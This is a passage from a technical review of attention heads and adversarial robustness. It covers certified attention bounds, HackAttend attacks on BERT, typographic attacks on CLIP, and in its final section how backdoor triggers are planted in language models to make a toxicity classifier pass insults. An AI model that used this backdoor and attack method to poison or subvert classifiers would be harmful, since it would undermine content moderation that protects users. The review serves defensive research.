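The number $c$ is the gap on the clean input, which is negative because $j^*$ receives the most attention there. The coefficients in $b$ and $H$ depend on the model's weights and grow with $\epsilon$. The right-hand side sums the largest possible contribution from each term. If the total is negative for every other token, $j^*$ remains the most-attended token throughout the region.

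Suppose the gap is $-1+0.3\alpha_1-0.2\alpha_2+0.1\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The upper bound is −0.4, so the gap is negative for every allowed input. Doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the coefficients of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ and quadruples that of $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, so the bound rises to +0.4. The largest gap that any allowed input can reach is then −0.4, but the bound is too loose to prove that the gap stays negative. A head without a certificate may therefore be stable.

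In GPT-2 Small's first layer, the bounds are fairly tight. At $\epsilon=0.001$ they certified the most-attended token in 70.2% of cases, and an attack failed to change it in 72.7%. The gap was wider in the second layer, where the figures were 47.9% and 78.1%. Beyond the first layer, the calculation also relies on an error estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor. When Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2's predictions with a factor of 1.5, an attack broke two of the certified cases, so they raised the factor to 2.

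### What the three certificates cover

Zhang and colleagues certify three properties, including which token receives the most attention. All three calculations use the fact that attention weights add up to 1, so one token can gain only as much weight as the others lose.

Suppose the bounds allow "imbeciles" between 0.45 and 0.65 of a token's attention, "observations" between 0.25 and 0.45, and "most" between 0.15 and 0.25. "Imbeciles" always gets the most attention, even though its range and the range for "observations" meet at 0.45. The three weights must sum to 1, so when "imbeciles" has 0.45 and "most" has its minimum of 0.15, only 0.40 remains for "observations".

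The second property is the total attention on a chosen set of tokens $E$. If $\underline{s}_j$ and $\overline{s}_j$ are the lowest and highest possible weights of token $j$, the smallest possible total is

$$\max\Big(\sum_{j\in E}\underline{s}_j,\;\;1-\sum_{j\notin E}\overline{s}_j\Big)$$

"Imbeciles" and "observations" together always get at least 0.75, because "most" can get no more than 0.25. The head passes if this minimum is above a threshold that the researcher sets.

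The third property is entropy, $-\sum_j s_j\log s_j$, which is zero when all the attention is on one token and highest when the head spreads it evenly. The certificate gives the range of possible values. A narrow range means the attention stays about equally focused, though perhaps on different tokens.

Some of the GPT-2 results for attention mass and entropy can't be right as reported. In the first layer at $\epsilon=0.005$, Zhang and colleagues certified the attention mass in 85.4% of cases, but it withstood their attack in only 44.8%. A valid certificate rules out every successful attack in the region, so the certified share can't exceed the share that withstands the attack. They explain that the attack disrupts attention in cases that the method certifies, which would make those certificates wrong. The comparison of heads below uses only the results for the most-attended token in this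 layer, which don't have this problem.

### Two heads with the same label

A duplicate-token head attends from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Earlier researchers had labeled heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 Small (heads 1 and 10 in layer 0) as duplicate-token heads after studying clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences that each repeat a name, and tested these two heads and two others at the name's second occurrence.

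| Head | Clean sentences with the pattern | Certified, $\epsilon=0.0005$ | Certified, $\epsilon=0.001$ | Certified, $\epsilon=0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (labelled) | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.1 (labelled) | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

Counting the clean sentences on which a head shows the right pattern is a poor way to rank heads by stability. Head 0.5 matched head 0.10 on all but one clean sentence, yet at $\epsilon=0.001$ it kept its certificate on only 3% of them. Head 0.6 showed the pattern less often than head 0.1 but was much more stable. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between the two labelled heads invisible to single-input inspection, but that description fits head 0.5 better than head 0.1, which already lacked the pattern on 24 of the 60 clean sentences.

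The ranking also depends on the text. At $\epsilon=0.002$, head 0.10 had no certificates on the name sentences, but it kept its certificate on 73% of 30 other prompts, in which the last token repeated the first.

These changes are much smaller than a word substitution. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between two words in BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, as the largest difference between corresponding numbers in their vectors. The two closest words in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart, and a typical word is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. Replacing "observations" with "terms" would almost certainly change the vector by more than 0.002, so a certificate of that size doesn't protect against it.

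In a variation closer to real edits, Zhang and colleagues took five paraphrases of a sentence and bounded attention over every blend of their vectors, a region up to 3,500 times as wide as the original one. Both first-layer heads of BERT-tiny had passed all three tests in the small region. In the larger region, across three sets of paraphrases, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%. An attacker can still choose a word that appears in none of the five paraphrases.

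A list of crucial heads may also hold only near the inputs used to find it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies circuits in image classifiers and requires a circuit's output to stay close to the whole model's output for every input in a region. Circuits that standard methods chose from sample inputs stopped matching the model after even infinitesimal changes to those inputs. The paper's method can also certify a circuit for a whole range of replacement values, so there is no need to choose between zeros, an average and a borrowed output. The tests did not include text classifiers, but the result is a reason to doubt that heads which matter on one set of comments will matter on slightly different ones.

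### The steadier head was the useless one

Zhang and colleagues' pruning test asks whether any measurement on clean inputs would have told a developer which head of their tiny two-head transformer to keep. The clean measurements pointed the wrong way or hardly differed:

| Measurement | Responsive head | Steadier head |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy lost when removed | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the input gradient | 0.0000027 | 0.131 |
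| Entropy of attention | 1.69 | 1.58 |
| Attention on the key token | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Most-attended token certified, $\epsilon=0.02$ | 72% | 97% |
| Accuracy under attack with only this head, $\epsilon=0.02$ or $0.05$ | 100% | 90% |

A developer who pruned by gradient would have removed the responsive head, whose gradient was about 50,000 times smaller, and so would one who assumed that stable attention means robustness. Zhang and colleagues chose correctly because they knew the task needs attention that follows the content, so they took the steadier head's high score as a sign that it was inert.

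The measurements on clean inputs only partly fit that explanation. With six tokens, uniform attention would put about 0.17 on each, but the supposedly inert head put 0.38 on the key token, more than the responsive head did. It may have identified the token in a way that was less reliable under attack. Either way, its stable attention pattern did not make the model robust.

The accuracies also come in steps of ten points, which suggests about ten test inputs per model, so the difference between 100% and 90% may be a single input. The 20 retrained models provide better evidence. At $\epsilon=0.05$, the certificate rule and the gradient rule kept the same head in 12 of them, so only the other 8 can be used to compare the rules. The certificate rule did better in all 8, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the rules were equally good. At ten inputs per model, the six-point gap between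 the two rules' averages amounts to 12 inputs out of about 200.

Whether the result carries over to real language models is an open question. The rule also depends on the task. Favouring the responsive head might be the wrong choice if a task could be solved without attention that follows the content.

### Heads that help by ignoring the image

Steady attention was an advantage in a study of vision-language models, which connect images with text. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it with written descriptions, with FARE, a version of CLIP trained further on adversarial images. They replaced CLIP's components with FARE's one by one, starting at the input. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 55.0% after they replaced the embedding layer, and to 80.7% after they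 also replaced the first attention block. Replacing later components added little.

That attention block's output barely depends on the image. Its outputs for a random photograph and a blank white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

Nie and colleagues then calculated Shapley values for FARE's first-layer heads on attacked Caltech256 images. The heads that contributed most to robustness fixed their attention on pure white regions, often in the background. Nie and colleagues suggest that this helps because a small change to a pixel matters little where the image is already almost white. A small minority of heads slightly reduced robustness. Their attention was more diffuse and followed objects, as in ordinary CLIP.

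They did not calculate Shapley values on clean images, so the slightly harmful heads could still be useful on those images. Another experiment gives indirect evidence about the first layer as a whole. In ordinary CLIP, they largely or completely replaced the first attention block's output with vectors that are the same for every image. They also combined this with a filter that removes fine detail from the image.

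| Images | Clean, ordinary CLIP | Clean, fixed output | Attacked, fixed output | Attacked, fixed output and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech256) | 88.1% | 88.3% | 44.2% | 82.5% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 66.8% | 67.2% | 17.6% | 58.2% |
| Food (Food101) | 90.8% | 84.1% | 16.3% | 71.3% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 54.8% | 42.2% | 1.8% | 36.7% |

Ordinary CLIP scored 0% on the attacked images in all four sets. On objects and scenes, fixing the output did not reduce clean accuracy, so the first-layer heads appeared vulnerable but not crucial. On food and satellite images, the same heads were also crucial. A clean test on object photographs would not have revealed the 12.6-point loss on satellite images.

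Making the model robust also reduced clean accuracy less when Nie and colleagues confined the changes to the start of the network. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy on clean images was 69.8% for ordinary CLIP, 56.2% for FARE, and 64.5% for ordinary CLIP with the filter and a fixed output taken from FARE. This last model was also slightly more robust than FARE, so much of FARE's loss in clean accuracy seems to come from changes that weren't needed for robustness.

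The two studies are compatible. A head whose output never changes gives an attacker nothing to manipulate, but the model still needs some other component to read the input. CLIP has many later layers that can do this, while the tiny transformer had very little else that could once it was reduced to its steadier head.

### Attacking the attention scores directly

Before these studies, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, looked for weak points in BERT by changing its attention instead of the input text. Their program, HackAttend, blocks chosen entries in a head's attention table so that one token can no longer use information from another. An attacker who can only submit text could not do this, and they offer it as a way to study the model.

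HackAttend ranks the layers, and then the heads in each layer, by how far the probability of the right answer falls when it masks them. Within a head, it computes the gradient of the loss for each entry and blocks the 1% of entries with the largest gradients. If the answer is still right, it moves to the next head. Liong and colleagues tested these choices separately, and the table gives the share of correct answers that each version overturned:

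| Task | Random heads and entries | Heads by importance | Entries by gradient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 61.7% | 64.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 88.4% | 88.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 77.9% | 77.6% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

Ranking heads by importance made almost no difference to the success rate, but the search could go through all 144 heads, so their order had little chance to affect the final result. The number of tries is a fairer measure. With entries chosen at random, the importance ranking reduced the number of tries by 14% to 23% on the three reasoning tasks and not at all on SST-2. Knowing which heads the model needed for an input therefore helped only a little in finding a weak one.

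SST-2 is the closest of these tasks to toxicity detection, and it was by far the hardest to attack. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on individual keywords and less on attention between words. SST-2's sentences are also much shorter, so blocking 1% of the entries removes only a few connections. On the other tasks, successful attacks used the last layer most often, while on SST-2 no layer stood out.

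Liong and colleagues also proposed a defence, S-Attend, which blocks random attention entries during training. On ReClor, blocking half of the entries raised clean accuracy from 51.8% to 52.8%, and accuracy on texts from TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, from 0.8% to 51.4%. They call the set of attacked texts an augmented test set. If those texts were aimed at the ordinary model, the result doesn't show how S-Attend would handle new attack texts. HackAttend still overturned every correct ReClor answer when it blocked 1% of the attention entries, and 87.1% of them when it blocked 0.1%.

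Blocking entries changes only the attention weights, but an attacker who replaces a word also changes the values that the head averages. *ProTransformer* (2024) points out that an average is sensitive to outliers. A head's output is the vector $z$ that minimises $\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2$, where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value, so one distant value can shift the output substantially. In a BERT model for film reviews, altered words tended to lie further from the correct output than the words they replaced. A head can therefore fail even if its attention pattern stays the same, and none of the three attention certificates would detect this.

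### Which heads one input uses

A list of crucial heads reflects an average over many inputs, but the model may use different heads for different texts. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) found a separate set of heads for each input. They froze BERT's weights, put an adjustable gate on every head, and tuned the gates for ten steps to support the label the model had predicted. They kept the heads whose gates opened fastest, usually 20 to 40 of the 144.

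Texts with the same predicted label tended to use similar heads. Attacked texts grouped with ordinary texts of the class that the model mistook them for, and differed only moderately from the rest of that group. By this measure, a disguised insult that the model labels harmless would use much the same heads as a harmless comment. But the method makes this result likely, because it tunes the gates to support the predicted label even when that label is wrong.

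Biju and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish attacked texts from ordinary ones. It used the gates and the change in the prediction when the researchers switched off the middle layers' active heads and switched on the inactive ones. Its accuracy was 90.7% on SST-2 and ranged from 72.6% to 91.8% across ten tasks. A detector using only the gates reached 82.9% on SST-2. Detection may work partly because attacked texts lie closer to the decision boundary.

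This detector needs examples of attacks for training, so an operator who has only clean inputs can't use it. On SST-2, its accuracy on attack types left out of training was 57.8% when it was trained on a quarter of the 11 types and 82.7% when it was trained on three quarters. Biju and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the smaller amount of training data in the first case.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a later paper on detection, compares ways to find the altered words in Yelp reviews. When an attack had changed one to six words, a gradient ranking placed over 80% of them in its top 20. The share found by an attention ranking fell below 40% in the most heavily altered reviews, and the share found by a random ranking declined similarly.

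### Which clean signals predict failure

Of these signals, researchers have compared only the effect of removing heads on clean inputs with a word-substitution attack on toxicity classifiers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that this test identifies the most vulnerable head in the Jigsaw classifiers but not in Llama Guard 2. It works when an attack exploits a head that the classifier relies on, but an operator can't know beforehand whether an attack will do that.

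Attention patterns on clean inputs are worse predictors of which heads fail under attack, as heads 0.5 and 0.10 of GPT-2 show. A single gradient score for a whole head was misleading in the pruning test, but gradients for individual attention entries located weak points well in HackAttend. They worked well partly because HackAttend changes the same entries whose gradients it measures, which an attacker who can only edit text cannot do directly.

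Certified bounds predict whether a head's attention can move, at least in the first layer and for very small changes. Whether that movement is good or bad depends on the model. The responsive head kept the tiny transformer accurate, while the unresponsive heads protected FARE. An operator still has to attack a toxicity classifier to find its vulnerable heads.

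## Are the two sets easier to separate when errors come from one known cue?

The two sets are easier to separate when one known cue causes the errors and the classifier doesn't need that cue for its task. The best evidence comes from CLIP, the image classifier that Nie and colleagues compared with FARE. Researchers switched off 8 to 29 attention heads in five sizes of CLIP. This closed 62% to 74% of the accuracy gap between pictures with and without a misleading written word, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one percentage point. But the same heads were crucial when the task was to read text.

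### How a written word misleads CLIP

CLIP has one network that turns pictures into vectors and another that turns text into vectors. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP chooses the caption whose vector points most nearly the same way as the picture's. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of label $i$ as

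$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,x)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(w_j,x)/\tau)}$$

where $x$ is the picture's vector, $w_i$ is the vector of caption $i$, and $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how strongly CLIP favours the best match.

CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web to recognise objects and to read words inside pictures. A typographic attack exploits this by putting a misleading word in the picture. In one example from Azuma and Matsui, a dog wears a tag with "mouse" written on it, and CLIP labels the dog a mouse. When they wrote wrong labels on pictures from ten datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from about 62% to 35%.

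The attacker needs no gradient and no access to the model. The attack is unusually convenient for researchers because they know the right answer, the wrong answer and the position of the word in advance.

### Where the word enters the network

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used typographic attacks to look for the heads responsible. CLIP's picture network is a transformer that treats square patches of the picture as tokens. It also has a summary token, like the marker at the start of BERT's input. CLIP compares only the summary token's final vector with the captions.

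Researchers wrote wrong labels at random positions on photographs from ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 classes. For each layer, they trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the network's internal vector after that layer as input. One probe predicted the object from the summary token's vector, and the other predicted the written word.

The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. Attention raised the accuracy of both probes, while the feed-forward networks tended to lower it, so Hufe and colleagues searched only among the attention heads.

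A probe can show that the vector contains the word, but CLIP might not use that information. Testing this requires an intervention.

### How Dyslexify chooses heads

Dyslexify first scores each head by how much of its attention goes to text. If $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that the summary token pays to patch $t$ of picture $x$ in head $h$, the score is

$$T_h=\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

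The sums leave out the attention that the summary token pays to itself. If it puts 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on patches with text and 0.1 on other patches, the picture adds 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 to the head's score.

To calculate the scores, Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally had very little text. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve sharply only after the layers with these heads.

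Attention patterns are weak evidence of what a head does, but here they only set the order in which the program tries the heads. Starting with the highest-scoring head, it switches off each head along with those already chosen. If accuracy on attacked pictures doesn't rise, it skips the head. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a full point, or after ten skips in a row.

The program zeroes only what a chosen head adds to the summary token and leaves what it adds to the patches unchanged. This is enough to change the label, because CLIP takes the label from the summary token alone, and it disturbs the rest of the network less than removing the whole head would. However, the word stays in the patch vectors, so another head could still pass it on, and systems that use the patch vectors directly may get little protection.

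Hufe and colleagues also adjusted the chosen heads gradually. They fixed the summary token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and scaled its attention to the patches so that the total remained 1. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack, and lowering $\alpha$ strengthened it. Because the effect runs in both directions, general damage to the network could not easily explain it.

### Results across model sizes

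The table gives accuracy in percent before and after Hufe and colleagues switched off the chosen heads. The gap, calculated from their figures, is accuracy on ordinary pictures minus accuracy on attacked ones. The last column comes from a separate test in which CLIP had to choose from a short list the word shown in a picture.

| Model, smallest first | Heads off | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Gap | Reading words |
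|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 27.4 → 8.2 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 27.9 → 7.3 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 29.7 → 8.1 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 36.5 → 13.8 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 23.2 → 6.1 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Switching off the heads chosen with computer-generated text also helped against real notes stuck to objects. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of such attacks, although two have fewer than 200 pictures each. The method also worked on a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy with the text to 81.4%, and accuracy without it rose slightly, to 84.4%.

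An operator who only wants protection can use a simpler method, which is to blur any words in the picture. Hufe and colleagues did this with a text detector. On attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than with Dyslexify at every model size, and accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once the heads are turned off.

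### What the small cost shows about overlap

Accuracy on ordinary pictures drops only slightly, partly because the search stops before the drop reaches one point. The search would have rejected a vulnerable head that was also badly needed for recognising objects. The small drop alone is therefore poor evidence that the two sets of heads are separate.

The better evidence is how much of the gap the search closed within that limit. If the heads used to read words had also been the main ones used to recognise objects, the search would have stopped early and closed little of the gap. Losses were also mostly small on photographs of food and aircraft, which the search had not used. The largest were 1.2 and 1.7 points, both in ViT-L.

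These tests are more convincing than the toxicity study in one important respect, their starting accuracy. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested only attacks that had succeeded, so accuracy started near zero and could hardly fall. Hufe and colleagues tested all the attacked pictures, and the intact models classified 47% to 62% of them correctly, so disturbing the network at random could have lowered accuracy as well as raised it.

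Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested this directly. They chose text-reading heads with a method that needs no labels, then compared them with 20 random sets of the same size from the same late layers. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in points:

| Model | Attacked, chosen heads | Attacked, random heads: average (best) | Ordinary, chosen heads | Ordinary, random heads: average |
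|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 (+11.8) | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 (+11.7) | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 (+16.5) | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 (+16.4) | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 (+12.6) | −3.3 | −8.9 |

Random heads did much worse on average than the chosen heads, especially on ordinary pictures, so the recovery in CLIP does not come just from disturbing the network. On the largest model, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen heads, perhaps because it included several text-reading heads.

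The largest model also shows some overlap, since switching off its chosen heads cost 3.3 points on ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues reduced this cost to 0.4 points by switching off a head only when its output was unusually large. For each head $h$, they measured the size $\varphi_h(x)$ of what it adds to the summary token, and suppressed it on picture $x$ only if

$$\frac{\varphi_h(x)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}>\theta$$

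where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the average and standard deviation on pictures without text, and $\theta$ is a threshold they tuned on attacked pictures. On the largest model's attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, accuracy was even slightly higher than with permanent suppression, at 76.9% against 75.2%. On most other tests it was somewhat lower. So some of these heads do useful work on ordinary pictures, but an operator can leave them on for most of those pictures and still block much of the attack.

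The evidence is much weaker for systems that connect an image encoder to a language model. These usually pass all the patch vectors to the language model, so researchers must zero the head's whole output. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, an earlier paper from the same group, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report average gains of 0 to 1.7 points in seven such systems. The later paper compared the selected heads with one random set, which did about as well on two of three difficulty levels.

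### The same heads are crucial for reading

Whether the text-reading heads count as crucial depends on which clean inputs are used to test them. Switching them off barely affected object recognition, but it lowered word-reading accuracy by 12 to 31 points in the short-list test, so they are clearly crucial for that task. Hufe and colleagues therefore advise against using models with these heads switched off where reading text matters.

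In ViT-B, the head with the highest text score, head 5 in layer 6, seems to do the same thing on attacked and ordinary pictures. When a picture contains text, in this head the summary token attends more to the image patches and less to itself. Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in some ordinary pictures that produced the same response. The head responds correctly to text in both cases, and the error arises because CLIP uses that text to name the object.

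### Removing features instead of heads

Since one head can carry several features, removing only the features for written words might do less damage. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried this on a small CLIP model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a sum of learned features, only some of which are active at once:

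$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j$$

Each $n_j$ is the fixed direction for feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. The autoencoder split the 768-dimensional vectors into 49,152 features.

Joseph and colleagues compared ImageNet-100 pictures with and without an added word. They selected every feature whose average activation was at least 1 higher with the word, then included others that pointed in similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Setting them to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

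They compared this defence with Defense-Prefix, in which Azuma and Matsui leave the picture network alone and train one artificial word to go before each label in the captions. The figures are percentages of attacked pictures classified correctly:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72 | 67 | 79 |
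| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Dyslexify with ViT-B gained 12, 15 and 31 points on the same three collections, compared with 6, 4 and 25 for the autoencoder. But the two groups used different versions of CLIP with different starting accuracies, so this doesn't show that removing heads works better. Still, features have not yet shown the advantage one would expect from their finer detail.

Joseph and colleagues also tried two other known cues, blond hair in a classifier that labels portraits as male or female and a land or water background in a classifier that separates land birds from water birds. The results suggest that knowing the cue isn't enough to separate the two sets. Removing the matching features raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1% for portraits, but only from 22.4% to 24.6% for birds. When they accepted losses of up to four points in other groups, accuracy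 rose to 86.7% for portraits and 36.6% for birds.

They suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background becomes entangled with other features as it passes through the network. Hair colour and written words take up less of the picture, which may make them easier to remove separately.

### Actor names in film reviews

Text classifiers can depend on a known cue too. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actor names in film reviews so that a name predicted whether the review was positive or negative. The name doesn't reveal what the reviewer thought of the film, so a classifier that relies on it is using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label but isn't a good reason for it.

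Researchers studied the model's internal computation and found attention heads that focus on the names. These heads push the classifier towards a label before it has processed the whole review.

In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at an actor's name can depend only on the text up to that point. If a head already writes "positive" there, its output can't reflect the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues used this to build a detector, Head-based Token Attribution, which traces such early decisions back to the words that caused them.

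Eshuijs and colleagues report that switching off the heads involved in the shortcut can reduce its effect. This doesn't by itself show that the heads were unnecessary, because the difference in accuracy would also shrink if the classifier became worse at reviews without the names. There is also reason to expect some overlap, since a head that turns an actor's name into "positive" may do the same with "superb", which the classifier needs. To show that the heads are vulnerable but not crucial, researchers would need to find that switching them off leaves accuracy on reviews without the names unchanged.

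Developers can also discourage the shortcut during training. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used invariant risk minimisation, which favours patterns that predict the label equally well in several sets of training data. This reduced reliance on actor names, but cues with a meaning of their own required careful tuning of the method's penalty. Such cues may be harder to separate from the rest of the text whether the developer retrains the model or switches off heads.

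### Why a known cue gives a cleaner contrast

A researcher who controls the cue can choose the test inputs before seeing how the classifier responds. The gap is then the difference between results on the same pictures or reviews with and without the cue.

If a head carries only the cue, switching it off should raise accuracy on inputs that contain the cue and leave accuracy on other inputs unchanged. Optimised word substitutions are harder to interpret because the toxicity study kept only those that fooled the intact classifier. The substituted words and their positions also vary between comments, so a head's average effect may combine several unrelated causes.

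When the cue is known, researchers can also test which part of it the heads respond to. In the label-free study, Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letters in the same position. The ranking of heads by text sensitivity stayed nearly the same in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads therefore seem to respond to the shapes of letters, whether or not they form a word.

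They then used plain borders with no letters. In ViT-H/14, scores based on these borders were much worse than scores based on words at predicting which heads were worth switching off. In ViT-B/16 they were almost as good, so some of the smaller model's "text" heads probably respond to anything added at the edge of the picture. There is no obvious way to run this test on "observations" and "terms", because replacing either word changes the meaning, sound, frequency and fit with the sentence all at once.

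### Why the result may not carry over

CLIP can recognise a dog without reading the words in the image, but a toxicity classifier's only input is text. The heads that process "terms" in a disguised insult may also process "imbeciles". Switching off a head that reads text barely affects CLIP's performance on photographs, but it could make a toxicity classifier useless. The actor names are a closer comparison, but a review still makes sense without them, whereas an attacker can alter words that the classifier needs.

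An attacker who may change any word can use whichever feature works best on each comment, so different heads may be vulnerable on different comments. Even within typographic attacks, Liu and colleagues note that handwriting, extreme warping or very faint text might avoid the heads they selected. Word substitutions allow a much wider range of changes, and nobody can list all the cues in advance.

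## Are the two sets separate when the weakness was planted in training?

The heads a classifier needs and the heads a backdoor uses often overlap, even though an attacker who plants a backdoor has good reason to keep them separate. One defence, which prunes heads that seem to do little on clean text, has cut the success rate of simple backdoors from nearly 100% to 10–15%. But retraining without removing any heads worked about as well against those backdoors. Researchers who examined the heads that respond to a trigger found that several of them also have ordinary functions.

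### The attacker's two goals

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as the rare word "cf", to some training texts and gives those texts the label they want. The attacker then trains a model on these and untouched texts, and uploads it for others to download. A platform might train this model further on its own comments and get a toxicity classifier that works well in every test. The classifier would catch the insult about "imbeciles" but let it through if someone added "cf".

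Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, write the attacker's training goal as

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_p}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x\oplus t),y_t)\big]\Big\}$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned data, $x\oplus t$ a text with the trigger inserted, and $y_t$ the attacker's label. The first term keeps clean accuracy high. The attacker needs this because the platform has only clean text to test with, and would discard a model that did badly on it. Further training on clean text often leaves the backdoor intact, since the trigger almost never appears there and nothing corrects the model's response to it.

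This goal favours spare heads, because changing a head that the classifier relies on tends to raise the first term, while training a spare head to react to "cf" does not. But the first term depends only on what the model does on clean text. A head that adds 2.0 to the margin of the right label on an ordinary insult could learn to subtract 5.0 whenever "cf" is present, without changing the clean loss. If vulnerability is measured on triggered texts instead of adversarial examples, that head would be both crucial and vulnerable.

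An attacker who controls training can also choose which heads respond to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a doctoral thesis by Weimin Lyu, describes an extra training loss that makes selected heads concentrate on the trigger. The loss made backdoors more effective in several models, including toxicity classifiers, and clean accuracy changed little in the sentiment tests.

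### Heads that turn to the trigger

The same thesis describes *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, in which Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found that a trigger often draws a head's attention away from what the head normally attends to. They call this attention focus drifting.

Their definition starts with heads that have a clear focus. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, the head focuses on token $t$ when

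$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j}A_{ij}=t\Big]>\alpha$$

The left side is the share of tokens that attend to $t$ more than to any other token, and $\alpha$ is a threshold. A head qualifies if the inequality holds in enough sentences, and it drifts if its focus moves to the trigger when the trigger is inserted.

Lyu and colleagues sorted the heads by their usual focus. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words, such as "brilliant" in a film review. Separator heads focus on commas, full stops or BERT's special markers, and non-semantic heads on any other word. They then pruned the drifting heads of each type and measured how much accuracy on triggered reviews rose. These are the results for IMDB film reviews, where they had trained 450 backdoored models and 450 clean ones:

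| Type of head | Backdoored models with drift | Clean models with drift | Drifting heads per backdoored model | Accuracy regained by pruning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 79% | 10% | 4.9 | 2.17 |
| Separator | 86% | 1% | 13.9 | 22.29 |
| Non-semantic | 81% | 18% | 7.0 | 6.04 |
| All three | | | | 30.81 |

The result for separator heads surprised Lyu and colleagues, who had expected semantic heads to matter most for judging sentiment. They suggest that pruning separator heads helped most because there are more of them. On IMDB, this explains only part of the difference, because pruning recovered about 1.6 points per separator head, compared with 0.9 per non-semantic head and 0.4 per semantic head. Pruning a semantic head may also remove some of the evidence the classifier needs to choose the right label.

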